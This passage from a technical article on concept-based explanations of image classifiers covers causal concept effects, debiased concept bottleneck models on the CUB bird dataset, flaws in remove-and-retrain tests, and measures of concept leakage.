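With class-averaged concept labels, the positive examples would be all the pictures of some species, and the negative examples would be all the pictures of others. If the green-backed species in the data are mostly hummingbirds, the vector may represent long bills or flowers in the background as much as green. A 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends that all examples usually come from one class, to isolate a concept from others that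 correlate with the label. This is impossible with class averages, because they do not vary within a class.

### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) deals directly with correlations among the concepts. If cars and bicycles often appear together in the training pictures, an explanation based on correlation might list "car" as a reason for "bicycle" even when the network doesn't use the cars to recognise bicycles. In that case, editing out the cars would leave the network's output almost unchanged.

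They define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier's output $F(x)$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C, F) = E[F(x) \mid do(C=1)] - E[F(x) \mid do(C=0)].$$

The $do$ notation means that someone sets the concept in the picture and leaves all other concepts alone. Without it, the formula would compare pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that do not.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a network that classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Because they drew the bars, they could change the colour and measure its true effect, which was 0.00. Comparing red and green bars gave 0.21. Even a perfect classifier that ignored colour would give about 0.20, because 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal. TCAV gave 0.76. This score is on a different scale,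 since TCAV counts how often the slope is positive, not how large it is, but a user would still wrongly conclude that colour mattered. When 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars were red, the network did use colour, and the true effect was 0.58.

Nobody can redraw the scene in a real photograph, so Goyal and colleagues train a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, and average the difference in the classifier's output. This gave average effects of 0.02 and 0.59 for the two bar datasets. The method can also explain a single prediction. They trained one network on faces in which 95% of women and 5% of men wore glasses. For one picture, the network's predicted probability that the face was a woman's fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the generative model removed the glasses, an effect of 0.48. The main risk is that the generative model learns the same correlations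 and, for example, adds a car whenever it draws a bicycle.

Measuring the causal concept effect by changing the colour of a bar shows whether a classifier uses colour, but it cannot correct annotations that green light has distorted. The debiased score can correct such annotations, but it does not separate concepts that occur in the same species. If every black-winged species also has a black back, both concepts get high scores, even if the label predictor uses only one of them.

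## Testing whether the ranked concepts explain the prediction

Nobody has recorded the true concept values for the birds in CUB, so Bahadori and Heckerman could not use the photographs to check directly whether debiasing recovers them. They therefore tested their method first on artificial data with known concepts, then used indirect measures for the photographs.

### Recovering known concepts from artificial data

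Each artificial example starts with a label $y$ and a confounder $u$. Both are lists of 100 independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Four random matrices, $W_1$ to $W_4$, then produce the true concepts, the annotations and the "image":

$$d = W_1 y + \varepsilon_d, \qquad c = d + W_2 u, \qquad x = W_3 d + W_4 u + \varepsilon_x.$$

The matrix entries have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each number in $W_1 y$ and $W_2 u$ is a sum of 100 terms, each with a variance of 0.01, so its variance is about 1. The confounder therefore accounts for about half the variance of the annotations. Even if a network reproduced the annotations perfectly, its outputs would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the true concepts.

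Bahadori and Heckerman trained an ordinary model and a debiased one on samples of increasing size and measured how strongly the predicted concepts correlated with $W_1 y$. More data did not remove the ordinary model's bias. The debiased model came closer to the true concepts but could not recover them fully, because the 100 numbers in the image depend on 200 unknowns.

A second version made the effects of the label and the confounder orthogonal. The label influenced only 50 of the 100 directions in the concept space, and the confounder influenced only the other 50. The debiased model then approached perfect recovery as the sample grew.

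As in the green-light example, the debiased network can fully subtract the confounder's effect only if the image shows the confounder separately from the concepts. If the annotation and the image were both the single number $d + u$, the debiased output would be a fixed fraction of the ordinary one. The two outputs would then have the same correlation with $d$, so debiasing would not improve it.

The artificial data satisfy the method's assumptions by construction. The confounder is independent of the label and shifts every annotation by addition. The label also has no direct effect on the image, so the experiment does not test the claim that the method works with incomplete concepts.

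The experiment also includes almost no real differences between members of a class. The term for these differences, $\varepsilon_d$, has a standard deviation of 0.02 and accounts for about 0.04% of the variance of the true concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman got similar results with a standard deviation of 0.1, but even then the term accounts for only about 1% of the variance. They also compared the predictions with $W_1 y$, which leaves $\varepsilon_d$ out. The experiment therefore could not show what is lost by averaging away differences within a class, such as those between red males and brown females.

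### Accuracy and correlation on the bird photographs

On CUB, Bahadori and Heckerman compared the debiased model with an ordinary CBM. They published these results in 2021:

| Measure on test photographs | Ordinary CBM | Debiased CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 label accuracy | 39.5% | 49.3% |
| Correlation with species averages, all 312 concepts | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| The same for the ten suspect colour concepts | 0.283 | 0.389 |

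Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct species is among the model's five most probable. The gain of almost ten percentage points is large, but both models are weak. Koh and colleagues' sequential model, trained on majority votes, ranked the correct species first for about 76% of photographs. The debiased model also learns from species averages, so cleaner annotations cannot explain the whole difference, and other differences in training must contribute.

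The ordinary CBM in this comparison learned from the raw annotations, so the results do not show whether plain averages work better than the majority vote.

Higher label accuracy also does not mean that the concepts are more accurate. The CBMs with random strings as concepts demonstrate this, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) demonstrates it with random concept projections.

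The second gain, in correlation, is partly expected, because it is measured against the species averages, which the debiased model was trained to predict and the ordinary model was not. A model that identified every species perfectly and looked up its averages would score 1.0, while one that correctly distinguished red males from brown females of the same species would score lower.

The correlation rose by 0.106 for the ten colour concepts and by 0.102 for all 312. The colour concepts gained more in percentage terms (37% against 25%), but they started lower. There is thus little evidence that debiasing helped most where Bahadori and Heckerman suspected the strongest confounding. To test this, they would need reliable annotations of the test photographs, for example from birding experts.

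### Masking the lowest-ranked concepts

To test the rankings themselves, Bahadori and Heckerman used a remove-and-retrain test (ROAR). The idea is that a label predictor should not need the concepts that an explanation ranks as unimportant. The test has six steps:

1. For each photograph, sort the 312 concepts by their explanation score, which is the predicted value minus its average over all photographs.
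2. Mask the lowest-ranked 10% by setting their values to zero.
3. Retrain the label predictor on the masked concepts.
4. Measure its top-5 accuracy on test photographs with concepts masked in the same way.
5. Repeat this for 0%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and finally 95%.
6. Run the whole test three times, average the accuracies, and divide each model's curve by its own accuracy at 0%.

At 95%, about 16 concepts remain for each photograph. They are generally different ones for a crow and a cardinal.

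The debiased model's normalised curve stayed above the ordinary model's. Masking a small share of the concepts made both models more accurate, and the debiased model improved faster until 20% were masked. Its accuracy also fell less steeply once more than 80% were masked. Bahadori and Heckerman conclude that the debiased ranking is better at finding both the noisy concepts and the most explanatory ones. They add that predictions rely largely on a small set of concepts, since accuracy was still decent with 95% masked. But the 16 or so concepts that remain can differ between photographs, so the label predictor may still use most of the 312 concepts across the whole dataset.

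The normalisation favours the model that starts higher. If masking lowered both models by 10 percentage points, the debiased curve would fall to $39.3/49.3 = 0.80$ and the ordinary curve would fall further, to $29.5/39.5 = 0.75$.

With only three runs per model, the averages at one masking level must differ by about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. A consistent gap across many levels is more convincing than a gap at one, but the levels aren't independent because they share the same concept predictions and rankings. The test retrains only the label predictor, so repeating it doesn't show how much the curves would change with a new concept predictor or different training photographs.

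The comparison also lacks a random ranking, so the curves can't show how much either ranking improves on keeping 16 concepts at random. Random selection can do surprisingly well in such tests, as the original pixel experiments showed.

### Why the test needs retraining and a random ranking

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR to test methods that score the pixels of an image. ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the ranking is good.

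A network may fail on a damaged picture merely because it has never seen one like it, so retraining is necessary. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large photo collection, with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there.

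They then compared 18 methods of scoring pixels with a random ranking, using five training runs for each. The three basic methods did no better than the random ranking and often did worse. Only two methods, which both combine scores from several noisy copies of a picture, clearly beat the random ranking.

### Redundant concepts hide importance

If two features carry the same information, a model retrained without one can use the other and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed. They tested many levels of removal partly for this reason, expecting a sudden drop in accuracy to reveal such a set.

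CUB has many redundant concepts, such as "red crown" and "red nape", which often occur together. Heidemann (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models*, warns that when concepts are highly correlated, a model can predict one by using another as a proxy. In the masking test, the label predictor may have relied on "red nape", but masking it will do no harm as long as "red crown" remains. A flat curve therefore shows that the remaining concepts are enough to predict the species, but not whether the model used the masked ones.

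The result also depends on how the list divides the concepts. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) show in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAR can give different answers for the same data in different coordinates. In their simplest example, two data points differ in several coordinates, and accuracy falls only after the test has erased all of them. If a change of coordinates puts the whole difference into one coordinate, erasing that one is enough to lower accuracy. For CUB, a list with one "belly colour" concept instead of 15 would describe the same birds, but masking 95% of the list would remove different information.

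Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a related effect in an earlier version of CUB. They replaced half of each picture without using a model to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when the replaced pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.2% when they formed one random rectangle. Scattered pixels have intact neighbours that carry similar information, while a rectangle removes the neighbours too.

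Blurring a map of pixel scores makes the removed areas more compact. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. Related concepts may behave like neighbouring pixels. The debiased ranking in the earlier example puts red crown, forehead, throat and nape next to each other, and keeping or masking such a group together would affect the curve even if the ranking did not reflect how the model made its prediction.

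### The order of removal

Bahadori and Heckerman removed the lowest-ranked concepts first, the reverse of the original test. Hooker and colleagues also tried this order, which they called keep-and-retrain. On Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs, they found that the two orders can give very different results. In both columns, the new network sees only 10% of the pixels. With all pixels, it reaches 66.7% accuracy.

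| Ranking | Accuracy with the highest-ranked 10% | Accuracy with the lowest-ranked 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with guided backpropagation | 49.3% | 5.2% |

Integrated gradients, one of the basic methods, does very well in the first column, but the pixels it ranks lowest are almost as useful as those it ranks highest. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two successful noise-based techniques, does worse in the first column but separates useful from useless pixels far better. The test on CUB provides only the equivalent of the first column. Masking the highest-ranked concepts first would provide the equivalent of the second.

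Hooker and colleagues consider keep-and-retrain a much weaker way to distinguish between methods. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, disagree and argue that the fault lies in the standard order, which removes the highest-scoring features first. Many explanation methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. In a picture of a handwritten 7, for example, strokes that could equally belong to a 1 may get negative scores. The standard order leaves these strokes in place, and a new network can learn to recognise the 7 from them.

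Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from pictures of digits. Accuracy was 78.6% when they removed pixels at random and 97.0% when they removed those that integrated gradients ranked highest, which makes the method look worse than random. When they kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, accuracy was 99.0%, and integrated gradients performed best of the methods they compared, as its theory predicts.

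This gives some support to the order that Bahadori and Heckerman chose, but the argument applies only partly. The scores that Cai and colleagues tested measure how much a feature contributes to a prediction, while the debiased score measures only how far a concept is above its average. Missing attributes therefore rank last, so the test masks them first even when they are strong clues. For a species with red eyes, the high score of "red eye" may make up for masking "black eye", but not every absence has such a counterpart in the list. Cai and colleagues also use a version of the test that ranks features by the absolute value of their scores. For the debiased CBM, this version would keep informative absences and mask the concepts closest to average first.

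### The mask can reveal the species

The most serious problem is that the choice of masked features can reveal information about the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task in which a network predicts whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test removes those pixels. A retrained network can then predict the correct side from the position of the missing pixels.

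In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network was given only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels the test had removed. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one explanation method, compared with 85% with the full pictures.

Their analysis splits the result of the test into parts. Let $M$ be the mask and $\tilde c$ the features after masking. The mutual information $I(\tilde c; y)$ measures how much the masked features reveal about the label, and it largely determines the accuracy after retraining:

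$$I(\tilde c; y) = I(\tilde c; y \mid M) + I(M; y) - I(M; y \mid \tilde c).$$

The test should measure the first term, which is the information in the remaining values once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that cannot be inferred from the masked features. If every removed feature gets the same recognisable value, a network can infer the whole mask, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

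Rong and colleagues did not study concepts, but the CUB test probably has the same problem. Bahadori and Heckerman chose the masks separately for each photograph, from scores that depend on the species. If an ideal debiased network is certain of the species, every photograph of that species gets the same ranking and therefore the same mask. There are more than $10^{26}$ ways to choose 16 of 312 concepts, so two species are unlikely to share a mask unless their averages are very similar.

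In this ideal case, the mask alone would supply all $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits needed to identify one of 200 equally common species. The first term in the formula would be zero. We could replace every remaining concept value with 1, and the label predictor could still identify the species from the positions of the ones.

Setting masked concepts to zero makes it easy to tell which concepts were masked, because a network's continuous predictions are almost never exactly zero. The mask can therefore leak information about the species. In the order that Bahadori and Heckerman used, this leakage also makes a ranking look better, since high accuracy counts as success. The leakage probably helps the debiased model more than an ordinary one. An ordinary model's scores vary with the circumstances of each photograph, so a cormorant with green reflections gets a different mask from other cormorants.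 Debiased scores should vary less within a species, so the masks based on them should reveal the species more reliably.

Leakage could also explain why masking a few concepts improved accuracy. The debiased model's label predictor was originally trained on random draws from the predicted concept distribution. If the retraining also uses such draws, the mask adds information to them, because it is based on the mean predictions, which contain no sampling noise. Bahadori and Heckerman attribute the improvement to the removal of noisy concepts. This is also plausible, and their curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

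We don't know how large the effect was. With a top-5 accuracy of 49.3%, the debiased model was far from certain of the species, so its masks must have varied more than in the ideal case. The mask can also reveal only what the concept predictor has detected. But even if the debiased model's ranking were no better, we would expect leakage to give it a higher and flatter curve.

### A control for the mask

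Rong and colleagues reduced the leakage by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the holes hard to find. Before this change, the rankings of eight explanation methods under the two removal orders were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). Afterwards, their correlation was 0.61. Concepts have no spatial neighbours to average, so the CUB test would need a different way to reduce leakage.

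*Hide&Seek* (2026) states that leakage is impossible if the modified features follow the same distribution as the original ones, because a network then cannot detect which were replaced. For concepts, one could take each replacement value from a randomly chosen photograph. This would hide the mask better than zeros do, but it would produce combinations such as a red crown with a blue forehead, which might still reveal the replacements.

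A simpler remedy is Eval-X, a variant of ROAR that Park and colleagues describe. It trains one network on inputs with randomly chosen features masked, each with a probability of 50%. The network learns to cope with missing features, but it can't learn to associate a mask with a class, because the masks in training are random. For the debiased CBM, the control could work as follows:

1. Train one label predictor for each model on randomly masked concepts, and do not retrain it afterwards.
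2. Mask the test photographs' concepts according to each model's own ranking, and measure label accuracy at every level.
3. Do the same with a random ranking of the concepts.
4. Separately, train a label predictor on the masks alone, with 1 for every remaining concept and 0 for every masked one.

If the debiased ranking still beats random by more than the ordinary ranking does, it selects more informative concepts. If that difference disappears, and the masks alone predict the species better for the debiased model, the published gap came from leakage. Training should include heavy masking as well as the usual 50%, so that the label predictor is trained on some inputs with only 16 concepts. The control needs no new annotations and would take little compute, since the label predictor has only three layers.

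### Testing the original label predictor

Even without leakage, a test that trains a new label predictor cannot show what the original one used. Song and colleagues prove that a ranking can improve its ROAR result while losing all information about the model. In their example, the input is two coin flips and the label equals the first. One explanation gives the flip that a particular model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. Another always gives the first flip, regardless of the model. The latter gets the better result because removing the first flip always destroys the label information, even though this explanation contains no information about the model. The same objection applies to the debiased score, because its formula does not include the label predictor.

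Some newer tests remove concepts from the original model without retraining. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports how often removing the most influential concepts changes the predictions of CLIP, a vision-language model. On pictures from 100 classes, removing one changed 5.9% of predictions, and removing ten changed 16.9%. *FACE* (2025), a method that extracts concepts automatically from a trained network, uses similar scores for deleting and inserting concepts. Deletion had less effect on photographs of celebrities than on its other datasets, probably because there were only four classes.

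Without retraining, the replacement value matters a lot. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice can change which explanation method performs best. Zero means "definitely absent" for a concept score but a 50% probability for a logit. The concept's average over all photographs would be more neutral, and it matches the reference point of the debiased score. One could set the 15 highest-ranked concepts to their averages, recompute the label with the original label predictor, and compare the change with the change from resetting 15 random concepts.

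## Whether concept scores reflect visible evidence or only the class

An explanation can list exactly the concepts that the label predictor used and still mislead, because the concept scores may not be based on the parts of the image that the concepts describe. This is the main objection to class-level targets, which a network can match perfectly by recognising the species and outputting the concepts associated with it. A high score for "black wing" then means only that the bird is probably a crow, and its wings may not even be in the frame.

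In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of how far concept scores on CUB reflect the class instead of visible evidence. They tested a jointly trained CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM) and a series of models they built for the audit, all with the 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues selected. A CEM computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score. Its label predictor uses the mixed vectors instead of the scores. They compared training on class-level annotations, which come from the majority vote, with training on the workers' image-level annotations.

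### How often the two kinds of annotation disagree

Class-level and image-level annotations agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, but this figure is high partly because most concepts are absent from most birds. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the 112 concepts as 28 groups of mutually exclusive options, such as wing colours. A bird can then have at most 28 of them, so marking every concept as absent would match at least 75% of the class-level annotations.

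Unsure workers are not the main cause of the disagreement. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the judgements marked "definitely", which removed about 45% of the pairs, agreement rose only to 84%. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the vote had removed because too few pictures of the species show it. In the rest, the worker did not see an attribute that the vote marks as present, often because the body part is hidden.

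A concept predictor that exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% against the class-level annotations. The CBM and the CEM scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracies this high require a model to predict what is typical of the species, whether or not the picture shows it. But part of the gap may be harmless. If a worker overlooked a visible black wing and the vote corrected the mistake, a network that detects the wing will match the vote. Such corrections can't explain correct answers about parts that are out of the frame.

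Models trained on image-level annotations show the same ambiguity. On test pictures, the CBM and the CEM matched the image-level annotations 80% of the time and the class-level annotations, which they were not trained on, 84% of the time. The models may have averaged out the workers' mistakes, or they may have learned to infer concepts from the species.

### How much the scores reveal about the species

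Image-level annotations alone allow 37.5% species accuracy, so concept scores that contain only what the workers recorded should allow roughly the same. To test whether they contain more, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from its concept scores. They fitted a second probe after rounding the scores to yes or no, and a third to the CEM's internal vectors.

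| Model | Training annotations | Model's own label accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM | Image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM | Image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

If a model is more accurate than the first probe, its predictions depend on information outside the concept scores. The CEM with image-level annotations is 15 percentage points more accurate than the first probe, while the probe on the vectors matches the model's accuracy. A user who reads only this model's concept scores therefore misses part of the basis for its predictions.

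The CBM's gaps are much smaller, and its label predictor receives only the concept scores, so the class information must be in them. Rounding the scores is a common remedy for leakage because it removes any information carried by their exact values. With class-level targets, rounding lowers the CBM's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The species have different patterns of zeros and ones, so rounded scores that reproduce a species' pattern still identify it.

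### Where the class information enters

Saralajew and colleagues then changed one part of a model at a time. Their models compute features at many locations in the picture and compare them with a learned vector for each concept. The concept's score is the best match among these locations. In the main series, every concept has its own features, the targets are class-level, and no label loss affects the scores.

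A feature in ResNet50 can depend on most or all of the picture, while a feature in a BagNet depends only on a small square patch.

| Network | Width of the visible patch | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
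| BagNet-33 with label loss | 33 pixels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43% when the features were restricted to 33-pixel patches of a 224-pixel picture. The same model gave 25% with image-level targets, so the two results lie on either side of the 37.5% reference. Most of the class information in the ResNet50 scores seems to come from outside the local patch. But the networks differ in more than patch size, and Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the drop as an exact measure of cause and effect. Small patches also make some concepts, such as the shape of a wing, harder to detect.

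In the last row, joint training with the label loss made the scores more predictive of the species but lowered concept accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Another route for class information is the length of the feature vector. A standard CBM computes the score of concept $i$ as a dot product between the features $v(x)$ and a weight vector $w_i$:

$$s_i(x) = \|w_i\|\,\|v(x)\|\cos\theta_i.$$

The cosine measures how well the features match the concept. The two vector lengths only scale the score, so a long feature vector makes many scores extreme at once. In the standard CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in scores. When they fixed both lengths, concept accuracy hardly changed, but label accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

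### Which part of the bird the scores come from

BagNet's small patches let researchers trace each score to a place in the picture. For each concept, Saralajew and colleagues measured the distance from the best-matching patch to the relevant body part, whose position CUB records. They counted the location as correct if the distance was less than 15% of the picture's width, or about 34 pixels. They tested only concepts that the worker marked as present with reasonable certainty, that the model also predicted, and whose body part is visible.

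| Body part | Correct with class-level targets | Correct with image-level targets |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level targets, the model often predicted the colour of a belly or a wing from the head. A bird's head is distinctive, and anything that identifies the species also predicts all 112 class-level concepts. Image-level targets weaken this shortcut because they vary within a species. If workers mark "yellow belly" only when they can see the belly, the model can no longer reliably predict the annotation from the head alone.

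Image-level targets did not solve the problem, however. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues compared concepts that describe the same attribute on different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow throat. They measured how often the best match for each concept was closer to its own part than to the other one. This happened 51.9% of the time with class-level targets and 56.9% with image-level targets, compared with 50% expected by chance.

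### Blurring the evidence

The location test requires a network with small patches, but an occlusion test works for any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. As controls, they blurred a random area or an unrelated body part. If the "red crown" score depends on the crown, blurring the crown should lower the score much more than blurring a wing.

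| Model, with class-level targets | Fall in score | Excess over random area | Excess over unrelated part | Label predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

The two models use different scales and image preparation, so their rows can't be compared directly. The CEM's scores fell by almost the same small amount whichever part was blurred, but its label prediction changed in almost a fifth of cases. A user would have seen little in the scores to explain these changes.

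Blurring did lower BagNet-33's scores, but mainly for concepts on the head. Those scores fell by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for concepts elsewhere. This agrees with the location test, because blurring a belly has little effect on a "yellow belly" score that comes from the head.

### What this means for the debiased model

The audit did not test Bahadori and Heckerman's model, but its findings are relevant to the debiased targets because these are also identical for all pictures of a species. An ideal debiased network would do badly in the occlusion test, since its scores depend on the picture only through the class probabilities. Blurring a cormorant's back would leave the "green back" score at 0.12 if the bird was still recognisable by its head, while blurring the head could change all 312 scores.

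The real network may have relied less on the species, since it recognised them much less reliably than the models in the audit did.

The ordinary CBM in Bahadori and Heckerman's comparison learned from image-level annotations, which gave the more balanced locations in the audit. Debiasing may therefore have removed errors caused by green light but made the network more likely to infer a green back from the bird's head. Running the occlusion test on both models would show whether this happened, and CUB already contains the body part positions.

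### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information $I(c_i; y)$ is the amount by which knowing concept $i$ reduces it. Concept-to-label leakage is the extra share of this uncertainty that the predicted concept removes:

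$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)}.$$

Inter-concept leakage measures how much more closely two predicted concepts are related than the true ones. The strength $\rho$ of the relation between two concepts $a$ and $b$ is their mutual information, scaled by their entropies:

$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; \rho(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - \rho(c_i,c_j)\}.$$

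Both measures run from 0 to 1. If a predicted concept contains less information than the true one, the model has learned the concept poorly, and the measure is 0.

For a small example, suppose that a bird belongs to a certain group if it has a red crown, a red throat or both. The four combinations are equally common. The model predicts the throat perfectly but gives these scores for the crown:

| Red crown | Red throat | In the group | Predicted "red crown" score |
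|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the crown predictions are 100% accurate. But for a bird without a red crown, whether the score is 0.1 or 0.4 indicates whether it has a red throat, and therefore whether it belongs to the group.

The label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing the true crown removes 0.31 bits, or 38%, while knowing the predicted crown score removes all of it, so the concept-to-label leakage is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. The true crown and throat are independent, but the predicted crown score carries 0.5 bits of information about the throat. The two predicted concepts have entropies of 1.5 and 1 bits, so the inter-concept leakage is $0.5/\sqrt{1.5 \times 1} = 0.41$.

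Leakage like this matters when a user corrects the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues compared two CBMs that were almost equally accurate on a small artificial dataset (99.3% and 99.5% for concepts, 99.0% and 99.1% for labels). They then replaced all predicted concepts with the true values. One model did as well as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, and the other did 30 percentage points worse. The model that did worse had higher values on both leakage measures. Across CBMs trained on CUB, the same kind of gap correlated with concept-to-label leakage (0.72) and inter-concept leakage (0.67).

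Parisini and colleagues also looked for the causes of leakage. It increased when they gave concept errors less weight in training, or when they used logits for concepts that are either present or absent. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true relation between concepts and label was not linear, a linear label predictor increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the model encoded the missing relation in the concept scores.

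### The result depends on which annotations count as true

Both formulas compare the predicted concepts with the true ones, so the choice of annotations can determine whether a model is found to leak. Suppose two species are equally common, and a model's "red breast" score is 1 for every picture of species A and 0 for every picture of species B. The class-level annotations label all birds of species A as having a red breast and all birds of species B as not having one. The true concept and the score then identify the species equally well, so the concept-to-label leakage is 0.

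If image-level annotations record a red breast in 70% of the pictures of species A and 10% of those of species B, the true concept removes only 0.30 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. The leakage of the same score is then 0.70.

CUB has this problem on a large scale. Parisini and colleagues used class-level annotations, from which a classifier can predict the species with 100% accuracy. With image-level annotations of the same 112 concepts, the accuracy is 37.5%.

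The choice also affects which models researchers consider safe from leakage. Parisini and colleagues state that a "hard" CBM has no leakage by definition, because it learns the concepts without a label loss and rounds them before predicting the label. The audit's ResNet50 model also learned its concepts without a label loss, but a probe on its rounded scores identified the species in 72.6% of pictures, almost twice the rate possible from the image-level annotations.

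For the debiased CBM, using the class averages as the true concepts would make the measure useless. If all 200 species have different averages for "green back", the exact average identifies the species, so no model can have any concept-to-label leakage by this measure. Image-level annotations avoid this problem, but workers' mistakes make the recorded concepts less informative about the species, so a model that detects the concepts correctly may appear to leak.

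### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. If the concept list lacks something that the label depends on, a model that uses only those concepts cannot be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $r$ be the part of the model's representation that interventions do not change, and $\bar c_i$ the part that changes when a user corrects concept $i$. The subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$.

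$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

$$I(y; \bar c_i \mid r_i, \hat c_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$$

The first condition, sufficiency, requires $r$ to contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. The second, localisation, requires the information about each concept to be in the part of the model's representation that a correction changes. The term does not refer to location in the image.

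His main experiment used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. One model passed 500 extra unlabelled numbers to the label predictor along with the concepts. To make it respond properly to corrections, he added a loss on the labels it predicted when all 22 concepts were set to their true values. This leaky model reached 73.3% label accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without the extra numbers. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky one also benefited more from interventions.

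Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the leaky model still used the concepts in the same way by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two ordinary CBMs that differed only in their random starting values. Without the additional loss, only 2.0 matched. He asks why only one of the models should be called interpretable if their label predictors weigh the concepts so similarly.

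This is good evidence that leakage need not distort the role of the most important concepts. But the leaky model's 26-point advantage must come mostly from the 500 unlabelled numbers, which can have a large combined effect even if their individual weights are small. A list of the model's top five concepts would not explain what those numbers contribute to the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful.

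The experiment also took class-level annotations as true, so it does not show whether the 22 concept scores came from the right parts of the bird. The use of these annotations explains why Espinosa Zarlenga calls the full list of 112 concepts complete by construction, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete. The list is complete for the class-level annotations but not for what workers saw in each picture.

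The disagreement is partly about what to do when concepts are incomplete. Parisini and colleagues advise testing whether the true concepts can predict the label before building a CBM. They consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model if the concepts cannot predict the label and no further annotations are available. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be harmless, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes leakage about the label as useful if well controlled, but leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

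### When partial corrections do harm

In October 2026, Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published a proof that corrections can do harm even when these conditions hold. The proof uses a model whose additional information makes sense only in combination with the predicted concept.

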